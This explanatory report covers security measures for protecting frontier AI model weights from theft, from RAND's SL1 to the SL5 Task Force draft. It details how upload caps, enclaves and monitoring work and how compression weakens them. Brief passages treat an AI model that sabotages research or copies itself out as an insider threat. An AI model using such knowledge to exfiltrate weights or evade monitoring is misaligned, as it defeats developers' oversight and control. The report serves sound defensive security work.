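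RAND describes flaws in Ray, a software framework that many leading AI companies use to run models. The flaws let attackers compromise models, reach sensitive data and steal computing power to mine cryptocurrency. RAND does not say whether anyone copied weights, so these break-ins are hard to classify as leaks. The same access might have been enough to steal the weights.

### What the public record leaves out

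The LLaMA, Miqu and NovelAI leaks are publicly known because somebody posted the files for others to use. That makes them a very skewed sample. An intelligence service that stole a model would want to keep the theft secret to preserve its advantage and protect its methods.

RAND reports that most operations by advanced attackers last years before anyone discovers them. A 2017 RAND study of zero-days found a median of five years between an exploit developer discovering a flaw and an outsider detecting it. A company that discovers a theft may not announce it. RAND's SL2 benchmark requires companies to report severe breaches to law enforcement and "other relevant stakeholders", which need not include the public.

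The known cases are also weak evidence of how much harm a theft could do. After LLaMA leaked, The Verge quoted the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish, who predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". It also quoted Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who said that people had long warned of a wave of malicious use of language models, yet there did not seem to be any documented cases. The senators gave the example of a message LLaMA wrote impersonating someone's son and asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to write. A competent fraudster could write the same message unaided. LLaMA was weak by the standards of 2026, so its leak is little evidence of what would happen if someone stole a model that could help with a serious cyberattack.

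The known leaks give developers good reason to be careful about giving weights to partners and researchers. They cannot be used to estimate how often states steal weights, because a successful secret theft would leave no public record. Defences based only on these cases would be designed for people who want to share a model, and might do very little against a thief who intends to keep the weights private.

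## Levels 1 to 3 against amateurs, criminals and insiders

SL1 to SL3 protect against attackers who lack the resources of a state. Each level includes everything required by the levels below it, and RAND generally advises companies to get one level working well before they pay for the next. Several requirements appear at all three levels and become stricter with each level.

| | SL1 | SL2 | SL3 |
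|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weights may be | Mainly in a cloud provider's data centre | Only on servers | A few centrally managed locations |
| Proof of identity | Password plus a texted or app-generated code | Physical security key | Physical security key, with permissions that expire |
| Deadline for security updates | Two weeks, or a month in difficult cases | 7 days for staff devices, 21 for production systems | 2 days and 7 days for critical updates |
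| Testing | Yearly internal review | Accredited outside testers | Elite outside team with inside knowledge |
| Security team | Possibly one person | Qualified people on call at all hours | At least two dozen people or 5% of all staff, whichever is more |

This section illustrates how the levels differ with one example, in which a thief takes a work laptop from the car of a researcher at an AI company. RAND cites a real laptop theft, from a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee, in which the laptop held personal data on 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel.

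### SL1: ordinary good practice

SL1 is meant to stop attackers who try the same simple trick on thousands of targets and break into whichever ones are vulnerable. Most of its measures come with modern software and cloud services, so a company mainly has to switch them on and enforce them.

Guessing passwords is a typical attack of this kind. RAND cites data showing that 6% of passwords are among the 1,000 most common. At that rate, there is a 99.8% chance that at least one person at a company with 100 staff and no password rules uses such a password. Multifactor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, so a guessed password isn't enough to log in. Under the principle of least privilege, people get only the permissions they need for their role, so an attacker who gets into a recruiter's account can't open the weights. Regular updates fix published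 flaws, which amateurs can search for with ready-made tools.

RAND advises most companies at SL1 and SL2 to use standard security products, because home-made ones are more likely to introduce new flaws than to fix old ones. It also says that SL1 is reliable only against the most trivial attackers.

At SL1, the stolen laptop could contain the weights. The company keeps them mainly in the cloud, but according to Thiergart's talk *Security* (2025), developers sometimes still stored weights on researchers' laptops. The screen locks after about a minute, which is enough to keep out a thief who only wants to resell the machine. A more capable thief could remove the drive and read it on another computer. The weights file should be encrypted, but SL1 doesn't require full-disk encryption or a separate system for the keys, so the key could be on the same drive. The company can cut off the laptop's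 accounts, but it can't get the file back.

### SL2: closing the gaps

SL2 is meant to stop professional attackers, but even RAND's amateur class could afford some of their tools. RAND cites a phishing service that can get past multifactor authentication and reportedly costs $400 a month. Attackers usually do this by showing the victim a fake login page and passing the password and code on to the real one. A physical security key defeats this because its response works only for the genuine site. At SL2, staff must use the key for every sensitive interaction, unless they have used it in the last 60 seconds or so.

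Sensitive interactions include changes to any code that can reach the weights or to any setting that affects their security, because an attacker who can change the access rules can grant themselves access. The company records every such interaction in a log that nobody can edit afterwards, so an intruder can't erase the evidence.

The weights must be encrypted wherever they are stored. A key management system stores the decryption keys securely and requires people to prove who they are before using one, so a thief who copies only the encrypted file can't use it. Many later controls depend on keeping all the copies on a limited number of monitored servers, since a security team can't watch a copy it doesn't know about.

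Much of the rest of SL2 consists of finding weaknesses. Outside testers try to break in, the company invites the public to report flaws, and the security team sends employees fake phishing emails. SL2 also includes two measures specific to AI, adding secret text before each user's prompt and training the model on examples of known attacks, which RAND considers less reliable than most of the others. RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights says the measures at the lower levels closely match industry best practice, which most frontier developers may already follow.

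At SL2, the stolen laptop holds no weights and its whole disk is encrypted. The researcher can report the theft without being blamed, which makes a quick report more likely, and the security team can disable the machine remotely. A thief who knows the password still needs the researcher's security key.

The thief could also be the researcher, who already has the laptop, the password and the key. SL2 allows the whole relevant development team to access the weights. The log would record what the researcher did, and a search of the company's network might find a stray copy, but it would probably miss one on a drive at home. RAND leaves insider threats out of SL2, even though it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

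### SL3: assuming the attacker is already inside

A company at SL3 has to assume that an attacker may already be past its first line of defence. This helps explain why RAND puts a disgruntled employee in the same class as a crime syndicate. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo explained that an insider starts out behind that line, while a syndicate may get past it with a zero-day. Both then face many of the same obstacles. An outsider who takes over an employee's computer can also pass for that employee, so limiting what employees can do hinders both kinds of attacker.

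Some measures help against only criminals or only insiders. Background checks do nothing against a foreign ransomware gang, for example, and fast software updates do little against an employee with a grievance. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also add controls on insiders at the third level of their scheme for protecting algorithmic insights, after two levels that largely extend established practice.

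RAND's main theme for SL3 is reducing the attack surface, all the points where someone could try to get in. It quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who said of persistent attackers that "the attack surface is the vulnerability". Machines that hold the weights must not run less secure applications or serve other organisations, as cloud machines often do. At least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints must stand between the weights and any public space.

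### Fine-tuning a model without being able to copy it

The biggest change for researchers is that they can reach the weights only through a restricted interface, and RAND suggests three kinds. Suppose a researcher wants to fine-tune a model (train it further) on medical questions and answers.

With the first kind of interface, the researcher can use only functions that the security team has approved. RAND outlines two functions for this job, one that runs the model forwards and one that runs it backwards:

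1. The researcher's program turns a question into lists of numbers, called embedding vectors, and sends them to the server that holds the weights.
2. The server runs the model and returns the results from its final layer.
3. The program compares these results with the correct answer and calculates a gradient, which describes how the error would change if each result were slightly higher or lower. It sends the gradient to the server.
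4. The server works backwards through the model and returns the gradient for the original inputs.

RAND's outline ends there. To change the model itself, the server would also have to calculate a correction for every weight and apply it internally. The researcher could then use the improved model without seeing the weights.

Approving these functions takes more than checking that none of them copies the file. A function that returns one weight at a time may look harmless, but someone could call it repeatedly until they had all of them. Even a model's ordinary answers can reveal part of its weights. RAND cites researchers who used normal customer access to work out the embedding matrices of several OpenAI models.

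Fixed functions don't help a researcher who has invented a training method that needs its own code. The second kind of interface lets researchers upload any code to a secure server but limits how much data can leave it. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that an image of a chart, for example, would use up a lot of that limit, so the server should send only the underlying numbers and the researcher's own computer should draw the chart.

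RAND suggests an allowance of one gigabyte a month for each researcher. At that rate, one person would need 130 years to take a file the size of Kimi K3. Fifty people acting together, or an intruder who controlled 50 accounts, would need 31 months. A thief may need only part of the weights or a compressed copy, so RAND advises developers to assume the useful content is at least ten times smaller than the file. The group or intruder would then need only about three months.

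RAND also suggests limiting total output per year to less than 1% of the size of the weights. If 50 approved researchers each used their full allowance, their output would come to 600 gigabytes a year, or 38% of the Kimi K3 file. To stay within the limit, the developer of a model that size would have to cut each allowance to about 26 megabytes a month. That may be enough for text and figures, but it would seriously constrain anyone who needs to examine large amounts of data from inside the model.

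The third kind of interface, for such cases, is an isolated room with air-gapped computers. The researcher can run any code and see any output, but can't bring electronic devices in or take them out. The security relies on people being unable to carry much away on paper or in their heads. Such rooms are expensive and hard to provide for many people. RAND would allow up to 100 people to use the capped server and 50 to use the isolated room.

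### Approval, vetting and testing

An insider could get around these interfaces by rewriting them, so at SL3 at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, with no way to force a change through. Several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security, must also approve each full copy of the weights, such as one for a new data centre.

Under the insider threat programme, the company checks the background of every employee and screens those with access to sensitive systems every six months. It also teaches employees to recognise and report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US Department of Defense finding that, in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. This supports making it easy to report concerns, though the figure doesn't show how many innocent employees behaved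 the same way. The company also sets traps, such as a fake copy of the weights that triggers an alarm when someone opens it, but many experts think these are ineffective.

Thiergart argues that developers need to treat AI models as a new type of insider. Background checks and signed warnings make no sense for an AI agent, but limits on what an account can read and how much data can leave apply to agents as much as to people.

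Each of SL3's two independent security layers must keep the weights safe even if the other fails completely. Two programs on the same operating system would not qualify if a single flaw in that system could defeat both.

To test the layers, the company hires a red team, specialists who attack the system as a real adversary would. The company gives them a large budget, the system's design and source code, employee logins, and generally anything else that would help them test another part of the system. They test each layer separately, and if one fails, the whole system fails, even if the other layer would have stopped the attack. SL3 also includes the measures in NIST SP 800-171, a US standard for contractors that handle sensitive government information.

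At SL3, losing the laptop matters much less. A thief who has it unlocked, along with the researcher's password and security key, can use the same functions as the researcher until someone reports the theft. But they can't open the weights, and they can't change the interface without a colleague's approval. If the researcher has an account on the capped server, the thief could take up to a gigabyte that month, which is less than 0.1% of a file the size of Kimi K3. Using up the allowance quickly should also set off an alert. A dishonest researcher would face the same limits.

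### How many people should have access

A simple calculation supports the experts who wanted to cut access to the low tens of people. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris in 2024 that hundreds of people had access to the weights even at the labs that took security most seriously. In his view, no chief executive has 50 employees whom they can be 98% sure would never steal a model. Even with 50 such employees, the chance that none would steal it is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance that at least one would.

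Nevo called this estimate somewhat simplistic, and it probably overstates the danger. It treats a 2% doubt about a person as a 2% chance that they will steal the weights, and it assumes that each person decides independently. For 300 people, the same calculation makes a theft almost certain, yet nobody has traced any of the publicly known leaks to a developer's own employee. Secret thefts could explain some of the gap. The result also depends heavily on the starting figure. If each of the 50 people is 99.9% trustworthy, the chance of a leak falls to 5%, and nobody can measure trustworthiness precisely enough to tell 98% from 99.9%.

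Cutting access to the weights also makes it harder for some employees to contribute, as the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. Nevo accepted that labs need hundreds of people to work with the weights, including those who develop models, run the infrastructure and study how models work internally.

With restricted interfaces, Nevo's calculation applies mainly to the 20 people who may make copies. If each is 98% trustworthy, there is a 33% chance that at least one is willing to steal. But nobody can make a copy alone, and the chance that at least two are willing is only 6%. They would still have to find each other and get a senior executive's approval. On these assumptions, cutting the number of people from 50 to 20 roughly halves the risk, and requiring a second person's approval cuts the remaining risk by more than four-fifths.

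## Level 4 against ordinary state cyber operations

Software enforces most of SL3's defences, including the monthly output allowance and the two-person rule for code changes. A state is likely to have enough zero-days to take over the computers that run this software, and it could then switch the software off.

SL4 is meant to stop routine cyber operations by states and state-sponsored groups. RAND includes many intelligence agencies in this class of attacker, along with the strongest cyber powers, which each run 100 or more such operations a year. It cites allegations that North Korea invests $400 million to $800 million in cyber operations, which would pay for 40 to 80 operations at $10 million each, the maximum budget for this class. A leading cyber power could target every frontier developer and still have most of its capacity left, so a developer can need SL4 without being any state's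 top target.

Meeting the usual security requirements for critical infrastructure would not be enough to protect model weights from states. RAND cites a US intelligence assessment that several foreign agencies can penetrate and disrupt American critical infrastructure, and concludes that the security requirements and resources in those sectors don't reliably keep states out.

At SL4, the company no longer relies on software or general-purpose hardware for its most critical protections. RAND recommends building these into devices that can do only one simple thing, even if that means changing how data centres are set up. Such devices give an intruder much less to exploit than an ordinary server, which will run any program, including the intruder's.

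### Isolated storage with few connections

The developer first moves every copy of the weights into what RAND calls a protected setup, which is physically separate from everything else. It can be one machine or a whole data centre. Everything beyond its boundary counts as outside, including the developer's own offices.

The machines inside must not share a room with untrusted equipment, be visible through a window or stand near a thin wall next to an untrusted space. These precautions address eavesdropping and the simplest side-channel attacks. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't meet the requirements, and it requires any cloud arrangement to give the developer's hardware at least its own room.

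Next, technicians remove any communication hardware the machines don't need, such as cameras, speakers and Wi-Fi parts, and take out the USB ports or fill them with glue. Guards and electronic systems watch every way in, so that even two people acting together can't enter without someone else's approval. Nobody may bring a phone, laptop or memory stick inside or nearby.

The remaining connections all pass through specialised hardware that can't run arbitrary code. It accepts only simple requests to run the model or, if necessary, to train it. SL3's capped server for researchers' own code would also have to sit inside the protected setup, with its traffic passing through the same hardware.

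### How long it takes to copy a model

The company also limits how fast data can leave the protected setup. At SL3, the caps apply only to some of the ways of reaching the weights, and software can enforce them. At SL4, one cap covers the combined traffic of all continuous outgoing connections, and hardware enforces it. For example, the company can use cables that can't carry more than the cap allows, which an intruder can't change even by taking control of every computer inside.

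A model with one trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 2 terabytes. Copying it over a network at one gigabyte per second takes about 33 minutes. RAND's example of a suitable transfer cap is 5% of the size of the weights per year, which for this model is 100 gigabytes. That averages about 3.2 kilobytes per second, slower than a dial-up modem of the late 1990s.

| Bits per weight | Size | At 1 GB/s | At 1 MB/s | At 100 kB/s | At 100 GB a year |
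|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | 33 minutes | 23 days | 231 days | 20 years |
| 4 | 500 GB | 8 minutes | 6 days | 58 days | 5 years |
| 1 | 125 GB | 2 minutes | 35 hours | 14 days | 15 months |

The four-bit row is the realistic starting point because developers commonly run compressed copies of their models, and a thief may find one already made.

Recent research suggests that a thief could compress a model further than its developer would. Developers need the compressed model to run quickly, whereas a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with extra training. Brown, Rivera and colleagues tested this on two small open models from the Qwen2 family (*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, 2026). They compressed the first, which has 1.5 billion parameters, to 1.15 bits per weight and then retrained it on about 0.01% as much text as its developer had used. Its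 score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%.

The second model, with 7 billion parameters, did much worse. Its score dropped from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per weight, on a test where guessing gives about 25%. Brown and colleagues gave it only a twentieth as much retraining, which may explain the difference. Their abstract mentions compression of up to 100 times "with minimal trade-offs", but the evidence for the extreme figures is indirect. They measured how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-parameter model matched the originals, but did not fully test what the model could still do. Larger models seemed easier to compress by that measure, which is a bad sign for developers of frontier models. The one-bit row is best read as a plausible worst case.

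Brown and colleagues also tried to make weights harder to compress. Special training raised the cost of compression by only 3% to 10%, so developers can't rely on it to offset what a thief gains from compressing the weights. A hidden watermark, like Miqu's, was easy to add and survived further training, but the team didn't test whether someone could deliberately remove it.

A cap's value also depends on how well the company detects a theft in progress. If the daily chance of detection is *p*, a theft that takes *T* days goes undetected with probability (1 − *p*)ᵀ. Brown and colleagues assume a daily chance of 0.1%, which gives the five-year theft in the table a 16% chance of going undetected and the 15-month theft a 63% chance. At a daily chance of 1%, the 15-month theft would go undetected only 1% of the time. The formula treats the daily chance as fixed, although a thief who moves more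 data is presumably easier to detect. Still, a very strict cap may fail against a patient state if monitoring is poor.

### The argument over output limits

Later work has strengthened both sides of the dispute among RAND's experts over these limits.

The main argument for an upload cap is that it works however the thief got in. Ryan Greenblatt argued in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) that because weights are such large files, a developer might be able to set the limit so low that even an attacker with complete control of the servers running the model couldn't send them out. Such limits are also relatively simple to enforce. A later commenter on the piece added that slow enough transfers would force attackers to use physical methods. A state may well hesitate to do that, because its agents could be caught. But a cap doesn't stop someone from carrying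 out a drive, so guards are still needed.

The strongest objection to a cap on outgoing data is that a developer can't set it below the traffic it has to send customers. *Text compression can be used to help secure model weights*, a 2026 research post, roughly estimated that OpenAI produces one terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model takes up about one terabyte. A cap just high enough for that traffic would delay a thief by about a day.

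A reader replied that a thief using the whole allowance would crowd out every customer, and somebody would notice if all of OpenAI's requests failed for 24 hours. A thief is therefore limited to the spare capacity above normal traffic, plus whatever they can take before someone reacts. The post's author agreed and described the cap as a way to buy time for detection. That time matters most when a thief could otherwise take the whole model before anyone could respond to an alarm.

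Compressing the legitimate traffic would allow a tighter cap. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, note that text generally compresses better than weights. They used a language model to losslessly compress text from real chatbot conversations to about 9% of its original size. That would turn one day of delay into about 11, although a thief could cancel some of the gain by compressing the weights.

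In a far more extreme method, a small model outside the barrier drafts an answer and a strong model inside replies only "yes" or "no" to ten questions about it. The small model then corrected 7% to 38% of its mistakes on hard tests and 23% to 72% on easier ones, which isn't reliable enough for a real service.

Images and video make the problem worse. Brown and colleagues estimate that adding one image to a user's ten pages of text a day multiplies the data sent by about 50. They suggest keeping the language model's servers physically separate from those that assemble pictures and sound, so that the upload limit on the language model's servers only has to allow for text. They still call strict upload limits one of the "most straightforward and effective defenses", though their experiments show how compression weakens them.

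RAND's 5% figure doesn't seem workable for a large public service. One terabyte of text a day is 3,650 times the allowance of 100 gigabytes a year. If the company split this traffic evenly across ten data centres with separate caps, each would still send 365 times its allowance, or more than 30 times after compression. Such a strict cap is much more practical for a stored copy or a research cluster that sends out few results. RAND says the right threshold needs more research. Its experts may have disagreed partly because they were picturing different systems.

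In practice, developers have started with looser limits. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* described "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict outgoing traffic from the places that hold weights and let security systems block unusual transfers. The company hoped eventually to set the limits low enough to make it very difficult for a thief to finish stealing the weights before being detected. It also said that it had needed to understand how data left its systems for this work, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

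In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said the controls made copying "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. It described them as network-level restrictions but gave no figures, so it isn't clear how close they come to RAND's hardware cap. The controls were still on the company's list of security measures that August, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the next report. Both Anthropic reports put states with novel chains of zero-days outside the scope of the protections.

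A developer can check the content of outgoing traffic as well as its volume. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends combining checks on the model's output with traffic limits and a rule that every outgoing message must match an incoming request. Under that rule, an intruder inside can't send anything out unless someone outside requests it, and the developer can check who made the request.

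### Confidential computing

Encryption normally protects a file in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt the weights to use them. On an ordinary server, an attacker who controls the operating system at that moment may be able to read the decrypted weights from memory. Confidential computing prevents this by creating a protected area in the hardware that the operating system can't read.

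The weights would normally reach an accelerator, the kind of chip that does most of a model's arithmetic, in these steps:

1. When the accelerator starts, it calculates a cryptographic fingerprint of the software it has loaded. It signs the fingerprint with a secret key unique to that chip. This signed statement is called an attestation.
2. A separate key server checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches software the developer has approved.
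3. If both checks succeed, the server releases the key to the weights, encrypted so that only that chip can read it. Otherwise the weights stay locked.
4. The weights arrive in encrypted form, and the accelerator decrypts them inside its protected area.
5. The approved software runs the model, and the chip encrypts the results before they pass through the rest of the machine.

An attacker who has taken over the rest of the machine sees only encrypted data. If the attacker changes the software on the chip, the fingerprint changes and the key server does not release the key.

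RAND's conditions for SL4 are stricter in one respect. The protected hardware must generate the key to the weights itself and never release it, so there would be no central key server worth attacking. The hardware may run only audited code that the developer has signed and that outputs only the model's answers. Attestation proves which program is running but can't show that the program is safe, so code with a flaw that leaks weights will still pass attestation if the developer approves it.

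RAND also requires protection against physical attacks, which accelerators lacked in 2024. They still lacked it in March 2026, according to the technology review in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the next level up. Vendors' security promises excluded physical attacks, such as intercepting data on the connections between components or tampering with the chip and its memory. This exclusion is a problem at SL4 because a state can plausibly attempt such attacks through a bribed technician or a break-in. Until vendors close the gap, developers have to depend on guards and locked rooms to keep people away from the hardware.

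Thiergart and colleagues found two other weaknesses. On Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, isolating the memory and verifying the code depend on a protected area in the server's main processor, so a flaw there could undermine the accelerator's security too. Current products also cannot stop someone from combining several approved operations into a sequence that leaks data. A 2024 research design called Ascend-CC addresses both problems by letting the accelerator control its own memory and attest to the order of its tasks. Alternatively, a developer could combine the steps of a calculation into larger programs and check that none of them leaks data, alone or together. This requires no help from the chip maker but complicates the developer's software.

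New security features take years to design into a chip, so Thiergart and colleagues urge developers to approach vendors while the design can still change. RAND requires confidential computing only "when available", which lets a developer work towards SL4 before suitable chips exist. But a system without confidential computing would lack one of the protections the experts valued most.

### Slower changes, audited parts and staged thefts

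A state that has taken over two employees' laptops could defeat SL3's two-person rule by proposing a change from one and approving it from the other in the middle of the night. At SL4, changes to the code that controls access to the weights have to wait, for example at least 24 hours, so that several people can see them and object. The delay works only if somebody reads the proposals, and it slows urgent repairs.

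The company must also prevent intruders from editing its logs. It sends them over a link that physically carries data in only one direction, to a separate network that is otherwise air-gapped. Software compares every communication in the logs with a short list of behaviour that the security team understands. Anything else triggers an alert, and the team has to either explain it and add it to the list or treat it as a breach. This is feasible when the protected setup has only a few simple connections, but an ordinary office network would produce far too many alerts.

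Auditors have to examine the code built into every piece of hardware. RAND singles out network cards and graphics processors as particularly large gaps. The gap in graphics processors is serious because they are the accelerators that run most models. Devices with access to the weights may run only software that has passed a thorough review, unless there is an important business need. Popular machine-learning platforms probably wouldn't pass, because they are built on so much outside code. The developer would have to put great effort into securing them or write its own.

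The company tests these defenses by trying to steal its own weights. In an automatic test, a program inside the protected setup keeps trying to copy itself and contact an address on the internet. If it ever succeeds, the isolation has failed. In the other test, a team starts at the server that holds the weights and looks for unusual ways to get information out. Both tests begin where a successful intruder would end up, so they can expose a weak exit even if nobody has found a way in. They can't cover methods the testers haven't thought of, which is a real limitation against intelligence agencies.

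RAND therefore calls for security staff who know how such agencies work. The team grows to about 100 people, at least ten of whom have dealt first-hand with capable state attackers. Some members must be able to find important zero-days. The team can veto product and network decisions, even those with strong commercial reasons behind them. The company also adopts the controls of FedRAMP High, a US government standard for cloud services.

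Hardware can't stop a state from getting its own candidate hired or putting pressure on the company through an investor. For employees with direct access to the weights, RAND recommends screening comparable to the US programme for people who work with nuclear weapons. For other staff with access to internal systems, it recommends a programme like the one for handling classified data. The company also vets its investors and may occasionally test employees' integrity. RAND says it is unclear how well such tests predict behaviour, though some have deterred misconduct.

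### Four independent layers

SL4 doubles the number of independent security layers from two to four, because a state may have many zero-days and can use several in one operation. If each layer had a 30% chance of failing against a given operation, and the failures were unrelated, two layers would both fail in 9% of operations and four would all fail in 0.8%. Over ten operations, the chance of at least one theft would be 61% with two layers and 8% with four. These percentages are only illustrative, and the chance of theft would be higher if the layers shared a supplier, an administrator or a flaw.

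RAND doesn't specify which four defences a company should choose, but each has to protect the weights on its own, as at SL3. A hardware cap on output could do this against a thief working over the network, but not against one who steals the drives. Encryption that works only inside the chip could protect stolen drives, unless the thief can also tamper with the chip. A developer therefore has to count its defences separately for each route to the weights, and four will be hardest to find for the physical routes.

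## Level 5 against a state's top-priority operations

SL5 is meant to withstand the few operations that a leading state gives top priority. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, by Thiergart and colleagues, adopts RAND's description of the attacker, which assumes an effort comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion, backed by the resources of a state.

The same money would have paid for training Google's Gemini Ultra about five times. A state would probably spend it only on a model worth far more than its training bill, or on one it couldn't train itself. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a developer close to automating AI research. They note that in October 2025 OpenAI expected to have automated researchers by 2028. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation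 autonomously. Anyone who stole such a model would gain automated researchers as well as a product.

The draft therefore covers the weights as well as research and software that would help a rival build a comparable model, the data that goes into a model (which an attacker could poison) and the answers that come out (which a rival could use for distillation). It also treats an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the system as a kind of insider. Many defences against states should hinder such a model too, but the draft doesn't yet include measures designed specifically for it.

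### RAND's benchmark and why nobody could meet it

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible. It did not think off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. RAND left out measures that required novel research, but engineers still had to develop several of those it included. It also expected AI developers to need help from the national security community.

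At SL5, the developer can keep the weights in a completely isolated network, where training and much of the research would take place. Several people must approve anything that leaves, including paper documents. Data leaves on encrypted media that are easy to destroy and hold at most a hundredth of the weights. For the two-terabyte model in the SL4 example, the limit is 20 gigabytes per device. No more than 50 gigabytes may leave the network each month by all routes combined.

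This monthly cap of 50 gigabytes allows 600 gigabytes a year, six times what RAND's example for SL4 would allow for the same model. SL5 includes all of SL4's controls, so the stricter limit would still apply to any network connections, and the monthly cap would mainly restrict what people physically carry out. Under that cap, a four-bit copy would take ten months to remove and a one-bit copy ten or eleven weeks, so the people who approve each transfer matter at least as much as the cap.

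An isolated network can't serve customers, so RAND proposed storing models in use on a variant of the hardware security module, a sealed device that holds a secret key and uses it on request without revealing it. RAND's version would hold an entire model, answer questions and allow limited fine-tuning, but it would have no function for giving out the weights. It would also restrict the choice of loss function, the formula that scores a model's errors during training, because someone who could choose any loss function might be able to extract the weights through a long series of training requests.

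RAND knew of no such device in 2024. It left open how developers would copy a model to new modules when demand rose, or keep the weights synchronized across many chips during training. It also called for an enclosure at "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, a US standard for cryptographic devices. This must be an error, because the standard has only four levels.

Engineers evidently still had work to do two years later. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among possible security projects and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth. In September 2026 the company OPAQUE published an open standard for locking weights to approved hardware, but its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips, according to *A new open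 standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026).

Most of RAND's other SL5 measures already exist somewhere, but they are expensive or disruptive. Armed guards watch the site at all times, and nobody may work with the system alone. Inspectors check every device in the isolated network frequently, perhaps weekly, for drill holes, swapped cables and hidden electronics. Senior officials and people who handle sensitive material get bodyguards and counterintelligence support, which makes them harder to threaten or extort. Engineers formally verify the hardware that protects the weights, meaning they prove mathematically that its design meets its specification. They also keep calculation times independent of the weights, so that an outsider can't learn about the weights by timing the answers.

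RAND puts secrecy far above convenience. If someone loses a key, the data it protects is permanently lost, because a recovery system would give attackers another way in. If the isolated network breaks down, technicians are not allowed to plug in an outside device to find the fault, even during a critical outage. Thiergart and colleagues differ somewhat, listing availability as a security aim alongside confidentiality and integrity.

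SL5 also doubles the number of independent security layers from four to eight. If each layer had the 30% chance of failure used to illustrate SL4, and the failures were unrelated, all four layers would fail in about one operation in 120, and all eight in about one in 15,000. But if there were also a 1% chance that something defeated every layer at once, such as a corrupt administrator who controls them all, the total risk would be 1.8% with four layers and 1.0% with eight. On those figures, the developer would gain more from removing the shared weakness than from adding four layers.

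### The SL5 Task Force and its draft

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to turn RAND's top security level into something a developer could build. Thiergart, who co-leads it, said in May 2025 that it had around 40 people. By March 2026 its technical side alone had 100, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data-centre operators. The draft's acknowledgements include Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer; Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer; and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency (NSA), with a note that a mention does not imply endorsement.

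The SL5 Task Force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. It doesn't ask them to adopt it now. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group warned that current best practice falls short of SL5 and that, without a change of course, developers would probably automate AI research before they reached it.

Draft 0.1, published in March 2026, includes only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. It is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, so it lists only what SL5 adds or changes. A developer could therefore follow the whole draft and still fall well short of SL5. The standard was still at version 0.1 after an update on 4 June 2026, according to *About The Security Level 5 Task Force* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues,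 2026).

### An air-gapped network with enclaves inside it

The draft calls for an air-gapped SL5 Network, which researchers use for development and experiments. Inside it are one or more Weight Enclaves, the only places where systems may access the weights of "covered" models, meaning those the developer has decided need SL5.

An enclave runs as little software as possible, and only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed. Nobody may write and run code there interactively, as many researchers normally do. The outer network allows unreviewed code in confined machines. This split lets most research continue at close to normal speed, as long as it doesn't need the weights.

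Automated research could work as follows:

1. A covered model inside an enclave writes a plan for an experiment.
2. The plan passes to the outer network over a link whose capacity the hardware limits. The model's intermediate reasoning stays behind.
3. A less capable model in the outer network turns the plan into code and runs the experiment on a confined machine.
4. The results go back to the covered model, which plans the next experiment.

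An experiment that needs the covered model's own weights, such as trying a new fine-tuning method, has to run inside the enclave, so the developer must test and sign the code first.

The hardware limit should prevent theft of the weights even if nobody notices the attempt. The draft gives no figure because the right limit depends on the size of the model and the threat. According to the draft, the method works only if the model is much larger than the output that needs to leave, and other controls are needed if it isn't.

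Heavy automation would make that condition hard to meet. Suppose 10,000 copies of a model each write 100 tokens a second. At about four bytes per token, they would produce more than 10 terabytes of text a month, about 200 times the 50 gigabytes that RAND allows out of an isolated network. Compressing the text to 9% of its size, as Rinberg's team did with chatbot text, would still leave nearly 20 times that limit. This is why Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the reasoning, combining results inside the enclave and sending out only high-level plans.

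The outer network can span several sites, including offices in other cities. When it does, its traffic passes through two encryption devices in series, made by different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data. This is a looser air gap than a single sealed building provides. Thiergart and colleagues say they don't know whether even several such devices would protect a long-distance link against a state.

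Enclaves have stricter rules. Each must stay within one facility and may not connect directly to another enclave over a network. Any transfer above the limit must use encrypted physical media, which may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

### Buildings, racks and chips

People may use the SL5 Network only from a Red Zone, a hardened area with continuous walls, floor and ceiling. Windows are allowed only where safety codes require them, and they must be shielded and impossible to open. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, which stops anyone from slipping in behind an authorised person. Phones, cameras, microphones and wireless devices are banned.

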